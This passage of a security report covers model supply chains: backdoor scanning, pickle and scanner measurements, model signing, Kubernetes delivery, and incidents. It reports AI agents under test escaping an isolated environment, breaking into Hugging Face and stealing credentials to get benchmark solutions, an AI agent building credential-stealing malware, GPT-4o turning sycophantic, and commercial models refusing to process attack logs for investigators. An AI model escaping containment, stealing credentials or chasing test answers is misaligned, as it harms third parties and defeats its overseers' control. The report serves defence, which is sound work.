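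Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that poisoning cannot give the attacker the same protection. If training can teach a model the trigger rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many representative examples can learn the rule by running the same training, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacker and defender both succeeded on an easy rule and both failed on a hard one.

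Kaneko's proof requires that the rule reach the model only through the labels of the poisoned data. It also does not show where the defender can get the examples, so it does not guarantee that a scanner without examples will succeed.

Scanning is still useful because many attackers use poisoned data or simple triggers, which the theorem does not cover. To guard against a supplier who can plant a cryptographic backdoor, the customer needs to control the training itself. Repeating the training run with random numbers that the supplier did not choose would rule out the method of attack used in the proof for random features.

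### Checking a repaired model

The company in the example has version 2 with the fault, version 3 with the repair, and the trigger phrase. If version 1 predates the poisoned data, it can serve as the clean parent. The company should run each method on version 2 first, because a method that cannot find the known backdoor there provides no evidence that version 3 is free of it.

Version 2 is also useful for choosing test prompts. The company can shorten the phrase, replace words and move it around, and see which variants still cause a leak. It should then try those variants many times on version 3, including on the quantised copy. These tests are the most direct evidence that the repair worked, because the other methods can mislead in several ways:

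- If the repair taught the model to answer normally after the trigger, a search for the trigger may still find it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the trigger with normal answers, and their trigger search ranked it as high as in the backdoored models.
- The patch changed only the third shard. Khilar's method reads early layers, which are probably in the first shard, so its result would be the same whether or not the patch worked.
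- A weight comparison can come out clean while the backdoor still works. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still succeeded 97% of the time.
- A probe from version 2 may give wrong scores on version 3, since Shire and Kim found that model updates can upset a probe's threshold. The company should first recalibrate it on harmless prompts.

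Comparing version 3 with version 1 shows the combined effect of the original training and the repair, while comparing version 3 with version 2 shows only the repair. Neither comparison can reveal a backdoor that was already in version 1, because weights that are the same in both versions cancel out. If the company does not trust version 1, it needs an earlier parent to compare against or a scanner that works without a parent.

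The company may also want to know whether anything else triggers the same leak. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied how to find triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year, when the tester already knows the planted behaviour. Their methods recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, so the company cannot rely on such a search to rule out a second trigger.

How much a clean scan should reassure the company depends on the type of backdoor it has in mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that version 3 contains a second backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed answer. If the scanner finds 88% of these, as Microsoft's did, and raises no false alarms, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1.3%:

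0.10 × 0.12 / (0.10 × 0.12 + 0.90) ≈ 0.013

The same scan might detect almost no backdoors triggered by a topic, which would leave the chance near 10%. The signed test statement should therefore also name the types of backdoor the scanner can detect. It can state that these tests found no leak and no second trigger, but not that version 3 has no backdoors.

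## What measurements of model hubs and serving systems show

Most publishers of popular new models on Hugging Face now avoid pickle, but older pickle files remain in heavy use. Large scans have found malicious code in one in 900 to one in 8,000 models, depending on the sample. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but a server generally checks a downloaded model's signature only if someone has set up the check by hand.

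### Pickle and safetensors on Hugging Face

Kellas and colleagues counted file formats at ten points between January 2023 and March 2025, in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. The last count covered 16,661 repositories. About 44.9% contained pickle files and 21% offered no other format, including 29 of the 100 most-downloaded models. Pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month, and those with both pickle and safetensors had 1.70 billion. The second figure counts repository downloads, so it does not show how many people loaded the pickle file rather than the safetensors copy.

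Qin and colleagues sampled 10,023 newer repositories, created between July 2025 and June 2026 and also with more than 1,000 downloads a month. Only 9.3% contained pickle files, but one of these repositories, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million monthly downloads.

Pickle's share was 45% in a sample that includes old models that are still popular and 9% in one that leaves them out, so the two figures can't be read as a fall over time. The counting methods also differ, but this probably explains little of the gap. Kellas and colleagues counted by file extension, whereas Qin and colleagues checked the contents of files for which Hugging Face had no scan result. Of 10,125 files with a suspicious extension, only 580 turned out not to need pickle. The most likely explanation is that most new publishers have switched away from pickle and most old repositories have not.

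By contrast, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 6.6% of models with weights use safetensors, across about 2 million models on Hugging Face. That sample includes many models that hardly anyone downloads, so the samples of popular repositories are a better guide to what people load. Even so, 6.6% is surprisingly low for a format that became the default in 2023.

Safetensors does not help if a model needs its own Python code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, looked for such code on five hubs. They found it in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face (36,697 of 2.1 million), and in 3.20% and 4.65% on two other large hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope. On two small collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, every repository had it. They also ran four scanners on the repositories, including PickleScan and ModelScan, and none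 flagged anything in the code that runs when a model loads. These tools mainly inspect serialised model files, so this result does not show that the code is safe.

### Malicious models found by large scans

Three groups have scanned hubs for models that carry malicious code. For *Models Are Codes* (2024), Zhao, Hou and colleagues ran their tool MalHug for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face inside Ant Group, a financial technology company. MalHug extracts suspicious code from model files, traces where its data goes and compares it with known attack patterns.

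The second group built ModelTracer, the dynamic scanner from the earlier comparison of tools. In *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024) listed 555,755 Hugging Face repositories in March 2024 and analysed the 4,023 with the most downloads. The total of 12,793 models that Pradhan and colleagues give for ModelTracer probably includes several files per repository.

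Ali and Case covered three hubs with ModelShield, and took only models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026.

| Scan | Models scanned | Malicious models | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, copy of Hugging Face, 2024 | Over 705,000 | 91 | 13 |
| ModelTracer, popular Hugging Face models, 2024 | 12,793 | 14 | 109 |
| Ali and Case, Hugging Face, spring 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | 39 |
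| Ali and Case, ModelScope, spring 2026 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ali and Case, Kaggle, spring 2026 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The rates cannot show a trend, because one scan covered nearly everything on the hub, another covered the most popular models, and the third covered only new uploads. Casey and colleagues claim a margin of error of 2% for their sample, but that margin would hold only if they had drawn the repositories at random.

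At the Hugging Face rate, 30,000 models would include about 12 malicious ones, so finding none on ModelScope is unlikely to be luck. Finding none on Kaggle is weaker evidence, since the same rate would give only about four.

All the counts are lower bounds on the number of files with malicious code. A scan misses files that the owner or the hub deleted before it began, and files in formats the tool cannot read. MalHug, for instance, examines only pickle, its variants and one Keras format. ModelShield misses code that stays inactive during the test. An attacker can also test a file against the public scanners before uploading it. None of the three tools looks for backdoors in the weights, so the counts leave those out.

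But they could be higher than the number of attacks, because security researchers also upload harmful files to test hubs. Ali and Case describe only two of their 41 finds as real-world malware. The first collected information about the computer and sent it to an outside address. The second opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The second stayed on Hugging Face for three days and was downloaded 108 times before ModelShield found it.

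### Which hubs scan uploads, and how often scanners disagree

Siddiq and colleagues compared the hubs' documentation and public code as of October 2025.

| Hub | Checks on uploaded models |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automatic scans of every upload with ClamAV (general malware), PickleScan, TruffleHog (leaked passwords and keys) and commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog |
| OpenCSG | None documented |
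| ModelScope | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented; the loading tool can ask users whether they trust a repository |
| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review each contribution |

Pradhan and colleagues contradict one entry, reporting that OpenCSG uses a closed-source scanner called Gentel. OpenCSG may have added the scanner after October 2025 or never documented it. None of the five hubs runs custom model code in a sandbox.

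Hugging Face scans every upload, but 685 (7%) of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified had no valid scan result. One of these belonged to an IBM repository with 2.6 million monthly downloads. Qin and colleagues inspected the 685 files by hand and found nothing malicious. About a third of the files with a result were labelled "caution", which leaves the user to decide what to do.

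When its scanners disagree, Hugging Face shows the most severe label. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that only Protect AI's scanner caught a demonstration of one of the new Keras flaws, and users saw the warning because of this rule. Protect AI had added a definition for this type of flaw only after the flaw was published, so older results did not cover it. Protect AI and JFrog also flagged harmless Keras models that contained a small custom function, and under the same rule users see those false alarms too.

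Scanners disagreed widely on the 41 malicious models from the 2026 scan, which were real uploads. ModelScan detected 29% of them, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit, another static scanner, 93%. ModelScan and ModelAudit must therefore have disagreed on at least 26 of the 41. The ranking is also quite different from the laboratory results, in which Fickling came last, so one test collection is not enough to choose a scanner. These percentages are biased too, because the sample includes only models that ModelShield detected.

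*After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners on a registry of skills for AI agents. All three gave a usable result for 61,990 listings. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of these, but all three flagged only 446. Skills consist largely of instructions and scripts, so these figures do not apply to weight files. They do suggest that adding scanners without deciding how to settle their disagreements mostly creates work for reviewers.

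### Signing and verification in practice

NVIDIA's catalogue, NGC, is the clearest case of signing at scale, but it is small and one company controls it. In July 2024, before NVIDIA began signing, Zhao and colleagues counted 759 models on NGC and 752,269 on Hugging Face.

Kaggle has tried a design that could reach more publishers. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the hub signs them automatically through Sigstore, using the identity of the uploader's account. The hub then verifies the signature and displays the model as "signed". The case study describes the work as an integration into Kaggle in one place and as an experiment in another, so it is not evidence that Kaggle's models are generally signed.

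Automatic signing removes the effort that deters publishers, but the hub then does both the signing and the checking. Users who rely on the hub's "signed" label are trusting that the hub checked the signature, although the prototype also lets them download the signature and verify it themselves. Hugging Face's verified badge is weaker than either the label or a user's own check, because it confirms an organisation's identity but does not verify any particular file.

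The best evidence on how serving systems handle the models they download comes from KServe, a widely used system for running models on Kubernetes. By default, each time a server starts, a small program downloads the model from a storage service or Hugging Face without verifying it. The files at the model's address can also change over time.

### The Kubernetes delivery study

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, a July 2026 study, measured three ways of getting a model to a server. The first is an ordinary download from object storage, which keeps files at a web address. In the second, the publisher packs the model into a container image, the format clusters already use for software, and a helper container beside the model server makes the model available. The third attaches the packed model directly, using a newer Kubernetes feature called an image volume.

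Georgii Kliukovkin, the sole author, ran everything on one rented machine with the storage service next to it to keep network delays out of the results. The test files were the size of models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at 16 bits per weight, but consisted of random bytes plus one tiny working model. He repeated each measurement ten times, or five times for the largest size. The table gives the median time until the server returned its first prediction.

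| Delivery method | First start, 14 GB | First start, 140 GB | Later start, 14 GB | Later start, 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object storage | 2.3 min | 39 min | 2.1 min | 41 min |
| Image with helper container | 6.1 min | 77 min | 15 s | 16 s |
| Image volume | 7.4 min | 76 min | 11 s | 12 s |

The machine keeps a copy of an image after the first start, so the model's size hardly affects how long later starts take. With object storage, the machine keeps no such copy and downloads everything again. The first start from an image is slower because the software goes over the disk twice, first to write the packed data and then to unpack it.

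Kliukovkin wanted to add servers quickly, but the figures also matter for repairs, because a repaired model is new to every machine and so has the slow first start. The company in the example would need about seven minutes per machine to load a repaired 14-gigabyte model from an image, compared with two from object storage. A rollback to a version that the machine still holds would take about 11 seconds. During the largest downloads, the system kept stopping the download program for running out of memory until Kliukovkin quadrupled its memory limit. A team should check for this problem before an emergency.

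The order of events explains the study's finding that enforcement remains manual. Kubernetes can check a server's specification before starting the server. If the model is an image, the specification can include its digest, and existing tools can check the signature, although they need extra configuration to find it. If the model is in object storage, the download begins after this check, so no tool can inspect the model's bytes during the check.

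Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe's download program check a model's digest and signature. In its strict mode, the server would not start if either was wrong or if the signature was missing. Hashing the file during the download added less than 0.1% to the time for both 14 and 140 gigabytes. Hashing it afterwards added 7% and 53%, respectively, because the program had to read the file from disk again. He did not measure the signature check, which takes the same time for any size of model.

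The raw data are public, and the timings are reliable for comparing the methods on one machine. They do not cover a busy network or the time a GPU needs to load the weights. Kliukovkin wrote the image-volume code he tested, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the verification proposal when the study appeared. He based the statement about manual enforcement on his analysis of the available tools. He did not survey companies, some of which may have built their own checks.

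### How long old versions stay in use

Download counts measure how often people fetch a model but not which version they run afterwards, so the evidence on how long faulty versions stay in use is indirect. Users have been slow to move away from the pickle format, for example. Monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising two and a half years after Hugging Face released safetensors, a safer format, in September 2022. Users might react faster to a known fault than to a safer format, but publishers tend to keep the old pickle file after converting a model, and the same habit would leave a faulty file available next to the repaired one.

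Removing a model from a hub does not affect copies already downloaded. The reverse-shell model had been downloaded 108 times, and deleting it could only prevent new downloads. Siddiq and colleagues point out that loading tools cache models locally, so later loads can run the same malicious code without contacting the hub. In a Kubernetes cluster, the download program does not run again if only the model server restarts, so a server that recovers from a crash can keep using the old files.

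A server that downloads its model from a fixed address in object storage gets the repaired version at its next full start, if the publisher has replaced the files there. A server set to accept only one digest stays on the faulty version until somebody changes the setting. Setting a digest is still safer, because without one, an attacker who gained control of the storage could replace the model. But the company then needs a list of every place where it has set a digest.

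Fine-tuned descendants are harder to reach. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* counts 191,072 direct parent-child links among its roughly 2 million models, about one for every ten models. Many models have no parent on the hub, but others probably have one that their publishers did not name. A company that follows the links to warn the publishers of derived models will therefore miss some.

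### Official guidance and measured practice

In May 2025, the US agencies CISA, NSA and FBI and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*. It recommends that organisations track where their data come from, use hashes to check data in storage and in transit, and sign datasets. It also recommends that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. The guidance covers fine-tuning data as well as the original training data, so it applies to the examples a company uses to repair a model.

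The guidance is mainly about data, and signing only the data can leave code unsigned. Zhao and colleagues found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets on Hugging Face. At the time, Hugging Face's software ran a dataset's loading script by default when a user loaded the dataset. A company that follows the guidance should therefore sign the script together with the data.

Measured practice for models falls short of the same principles in both publishing and downloading. Few publishers provide a full record of origin, as Liu and Tsai found for quantised models, and KServe's default download checks neither a hash nor a signature. A company that runs its own servers can set the expected digest of the repaired model itself, without waiting for either to improve, and have the download stop if the files do not match. This check adds almost no time if the company hashes the files as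 they arrive.

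## What incidents show about recovery

In July 2026, an intruder gained write access to source code at Hugging Face. The company later reported that its published software packages matched their expected digests, and that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models its users share. The matching digests are positive evidence that the packages were unaltered, but how much the second finding reassures depends on how thorough the search was. As in five other incidents, outsiders could confirm only part of the recovery.

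### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The intruder was a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI had given its models a hacking benchmark, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped through an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, and then broke into Hugging Face. Both companies think the agents were trying to get the benchmark's solutions.

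The intrusion at Hugging Face began in the software that processes uploaded datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of its machines. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes this spread to a configuration error that gave one shared credential administrator rights on several clusters.

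The agents also obtained a key for signing identity tokens, which let them issue valid tokens. They used their write access to source code to open a proposed change to probe the automated build system. Several security tools had detected unusual activity, but nobody connected the signals in time. The intrusion began on 9 July and ended on 13 July, when the security team cut off the agents' network access.

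Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution, tightened the rules on what its clusters may run, and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes. Rebuilding was sensible because the agents had installed self-restarting programs on eleven machines, and a team trying to clean those machines could easily have missed one of the programs.

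Hugging Face revoked credentials before it knew whose models had attacked it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have credentials revoked and learned that this had already happened. Waiting to identify the attacker before replacing credentials gives the attacker more time to use them.

To check the result, Hugging Face reviewed its source code and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its build scripts. It also confirmed that its container images and packages matched their expected digests. It reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and those recovered from an outside machine the agents had used as a base.

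Investigators used AI because there were so many actions to analyse, but the commercial models they tried first refused to process the attack commands. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model vetted and ready before an incident. Companies should store the model and its digest outside the systems they may have to investigate, because a copy downloaded from a compromised server could have been altered.

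Hugging Face published much more about the attack than most victims do. Eleven days after the first disclosure, it released *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which traces the attack from the first access to its spread through the company's network.

Outsiders could confirm parts of this account. The agents had stored working files in two public repositories, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes how a security team recovered 510 of the 544 files. Their upload times cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108. OpenAI's report helps confirm the account because it comes from the other end of the attack. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI. However, InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) describes their work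 as an account of how the agents behaved, so it does not establish whether Hugging Face's files are intact.

Some details remained unclear after the first reports. The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI mentioned one flaw in Artifactory, while JFrog mentioned several. At the end of July, noze still listed independent forensic confirmation of Hugging Face's account as missing, although Hugging Face had said it was working with outside specialists.

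### "No evidence of tampering" and proof

In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said that container images and packages had been "verified clean", but it reported "no evidence of tampering" for public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site).

The digest comparison gives good assurance about the packages if the expected digests were stored where the agents could not change them. If the digests were in a repository the agents could write to, the agents could have altered both a package and its digest. Hugging Face's review of its source code makes such tampering unlikely.

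The claim about models is firmer in the later timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its summary, according to which the agents accessed five datasets connected with the benchmark and "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". The investigators reached this conclusion by reconstructing the attack, so it depends on how completely they could read the logs. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that the investigators found after working out the encoding. Investigators who stopped after the simple search could honestly have reported no evidence that the other secrets were stolen.

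The agents' behaviour is another reason to think the models are intact. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face said that every destructive command the agents sent to the company's cloud provider was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This evidence covers only these agents' commands to the cloud provider, and another intruder with the same access might have changed files.

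A publisher's signature would let users check a model without relying on the hub's logs. Suppose the company in the example had put version 3 on Hugging Face and signed it before 9 July, with a key or identity that Hugging Face did not control. After the intrusion, a customer could download the nine files and check them against that signature. If the check succeeded, the files would be the ones the company approved, whatever the agents had done on the servers. The customer would also need a version floor, because an intruder could replace version 3 with version 2, which has its own genuine signature.

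If a model is unsigned, a user can compare a new download with a copy or digest saved before 9 July. A match shows that the file has not changed since then. Someone who first downloaded the model in August has no such reference and has to trust Hugging Face's investigation.

Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Someone with a stolen upload token could replace a model through what looks like an ordinary update. Signing models with a separate identity protects against this, because the thief can upload a file but cannot sign it.

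Publishers can also avoid storing upload tokens in their build systems. Since June 2026, an automated build can upload a model by presenting the identity its platform gives it, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). Such a build has no long-lived token to steal, but this does not protect against an intruder already inside the hub.

### Malformed pickle files in early 2025

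In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code. The site had not marked them as unsafe. Loading either model would have opened a reverse shell to the attacker's machine.

The archives used an unusual compression method, which was probably why PickleScan didn't flag them. The pickle files inside were also damaged after the malicious part. PickleScan needed a valid file and stopped with an error, but Python carries out the instructions one by one and runs the malicious ones before it reaches the damage. ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless test files. PickleScan warned about the intact file but not the damaged one, though both ran their code when loaded.

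ReversingLabs reported the two models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to identify threats in damaged files. The PickleScan change matters more for recovery, because removing two models does not address other files with the same defect.

Older uploads then needed another scan with the new version. ReversingLabs' report doesn't mention a rescan. Hugging Face may still have done one, but users had no basis for assuming that old labels had been renewed.

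ReversingLabs published the repository names and the digests of four malicious files, so anyone could search a local cache for exact copies. Because PickleScan is open source, outsiders could also test the change to PickleScan with a harmless damaged file. Neither check could show who had downloaded the models before they were removed.

The danger in this case was probably small. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a trial of a new technique, and their unusual compression stopped PyTorch's standard loading function from opening them. The company sells a software scanner, which it says flagged the files, so it has a reason to stress the weaknesses of a free tool. However, others can easily repeat the test with two files.

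### A trust check at the wrong point

The flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, affected software on users' own machines. The library has about 7 million downloads a month. Some models need their own Python code, which the library is supposed to run only if the user has agreed.

Zaban and Shani explain in *FaceHugger* (2026) why this check could fail. The library fetched a model's configuration in one request and checked it for custom code. It then fetched the other files in a second request and decided again which code to load. If the repository changed between the requests, the library could run code it had never checked. In other cases, the two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, or the library skipped the first step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) gives the same cause for three variants reported by another researcher: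 the check was part of downloading the code instead of loading it.

Zaban and Shani of Zafran, a security software company, reported two flaws in diffusers on 19 March 2026. Version 0.38.0 fixed them by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. It was released about six weeks after the report, on 30 April according to Zafran or 1 May according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*. Public advisories followed in May. Zafran published its full report on 27 July, which gave users almost three months to update before the details appeared.

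Outsiders can verify this repair better than the others, since they can read the changed source code and test it. They can't easily establish whether anyone used the flaws before the fix. An attacker could have briefly changed a repository and then restored it, so an inspection of its current files would find nothing wrong. To find out, a user would need a record of the exact revision and files that the machine loaded. Zafran's report describes how the attacks could work but mentions no victims.

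A digest check can fail in the same way if the operator checks one set of files and the library fetches another. To be safe, the operator has to download one fixed revision, verify all of it, and load only that local copy. The library must also be up to date, because one of the variants affected local copies with custom code.

The repair did not address a similar flaw that Zaban and Shani found in transformers, the corresponding library for language models. After a user agrees to run a repository's code, the library may fetch a newer version than the one the user reviewed. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the flaw, but the report lists no version that fixes it. Pinning both the model and its code to specific revisions prevents the library from switching versions.

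### A malicious model without weights

On 24 November 2026, JFrog reported a series of Hugging Face repositories that stole credentials from anyone who loaded them unsafely. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. A new account first published what looked like a tuned version of Llama 3.2. The repository contained Python and pickle files with the same malicious code. Five hours later, the account changed its name and uploaded a second model, this time without weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning for it.

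The second model carried its harmful code in Python files, which pickle scanners do not check. The lack of a warning therefore meant only that the scanners had found nothing in the files they could check. If a hub shows nothing whether or not it has checked the code, users will probably assume that unchecked code has been approved.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day. The attack was meant to send stolen data to the attacker's own repositories on the site, where JFrog found none from a real victim. This is fairly good evidence that the attack had failed up to that point, but it covers only the collection points JFrog knew about.

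An AI agent built the first model and made the mistake of testing it on its own machine, where the malicious code stole and published the agent's own credentials. JFrog could tell from these credentials which software the attacker had used, but not who was directing it.

JFrog published detection rules that users could run on their stored models. ThreatRoundup also advises users to read a model's Python files before running them, and to let model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Blocking uploads would have stopped this theft even if someone had loaded the model, because the code sent the stolen data through Hugging Face.

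JFrog has several interests here. It sells security tools, and Hugging Face uses its scanner, among others. Four months earlier, OpenAI's agents had escaped through flaws in JFrog's Artifactory. None of this makes the report wrong, and Hugging Face disabled the repositories, so the finding doesn't depend on JFrog's word alone.

### Two changes at hosted services

Users of a hosted service never receive the model's files, so they have even less to check. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made its answers noticeably more flattering and agreeable. The update combined several training changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI explained in a post of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers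 had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and the next day it began rolling back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. Rolling back takes minutes on a single server that already holds the old files, but longer on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

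Going back to a known version also made that version's earlier test results valid again. But those tests had not measured sycophancy either, so they could show only that the old model was acceptable in other ways. OpenAI promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release and to add a test phase with volunteers. Users could notice that the answers had changed but could not confirm which weights had produced them.

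On 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt of the X account for Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok then began bringing up claims about "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the next day that the change had bypassed its review process. It announced that it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

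Publishing the prompts lets outsiders read and criticise them, but it does not show that the servers use the published text. An employee who can change the live prompt directly can leave the public copy unchanged. The review requirement matters more, provided the servers enforce it. They could accept only prompts signed by a build that runs after a second person has approved the change. An employee who bypassed the review would then have no valid signature. Outsiders would still have to trust xAI's account of how the servers work.

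### Where signing, provenance and scanning would have helped

The entries in this table are judgements based on the published accounts. They assume that somebody would have checked the signature, record or scan result.

| Incident | Signing | Provenance | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Lets users confirm a publisher's models afterwards | Helps find packages built during the intrusion | No help against stolen credentials |
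| Malformed pickle models | Helps only users who accept known publishers alone | Little help, since the attacker writes the record | Effective once the scanner can read damaged files |
| Diffusers flaws | Helps if the operator loads only the verified local files | Helps identify the revision in use | Helps only if scanner and loader read the same revision |
| Credential-stealing repositories | Helps only users who accept known publishers alone | Little help, since the attacker writes the record | Can catch the pickle files, but a pickle scanner misses the model without weights |
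| GPT-4o update | Identifies the exact version to restore | Shows which training changes the update contained | No help |
| Grok system prompt | Blocks the change if servers require a signature issued after review | Shows who made the change | No help |

Both sets of malicious uploads came from accounts with no established reputation. A company that accepts only its own signatures and those of a few suppliers would have refused these models without scanning them. But it also can't use models whose publishers don't sign them.

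Provenance would rarely have stopped these attacks, but it can show how far the damage extends. If the agents at Hugging Face had inserted a malicious commit, an uncompromised build system would have produced an accurate record for a package containing it. Someone would still have had to notice that nobody had approved the commit. The record would then have helped identify every package built from that commit.

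Signing, provenance and scanning would not have removed the need for the most urgent work after the July intrusion, which was replacing credentials and rebuilding machines. For the GPT-4o update, a sycophancy test before release would have been more useful than any check on the files.

### The limits of a few self-reported cases

Six incidents can't show how often models are attacked or how often a recovery fails. They became public because somebody noticed a problem and chose to report it. Hugging Face removed the reported malicious models within a day in both cases, but this is little evidence of how long unreported ones stay online.

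The people who report an incident have an interest in how it looks. A company that has been attacked has reason to stress that the damage was limited, and a company that sells scanners benefits if existing protection seems weak. Press coverage does not necessarily correct for this, and several articles about one investigation count as only one source of evidence. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* mainly repeats Hugging Face's disclosure, and CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’* relies largely on ReversingLabs.

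These cases also can't show which measure worked. Hugging Face changed its software, credentials, machines and alerts at about the same time. If no similar intrusion follows, any of these changes might be the reason, or nobody may have tried again. The November repositories targeted people who load models, not Hugging Face's own servers, so they don't test the July repairs.

No account of the six incidents describes a user checking the publisher's signature on a repaired model. The incidents therefore provide no direct evidence of how well signed releases work in a real recovery, including whether users would notice a failed check and know what to do.
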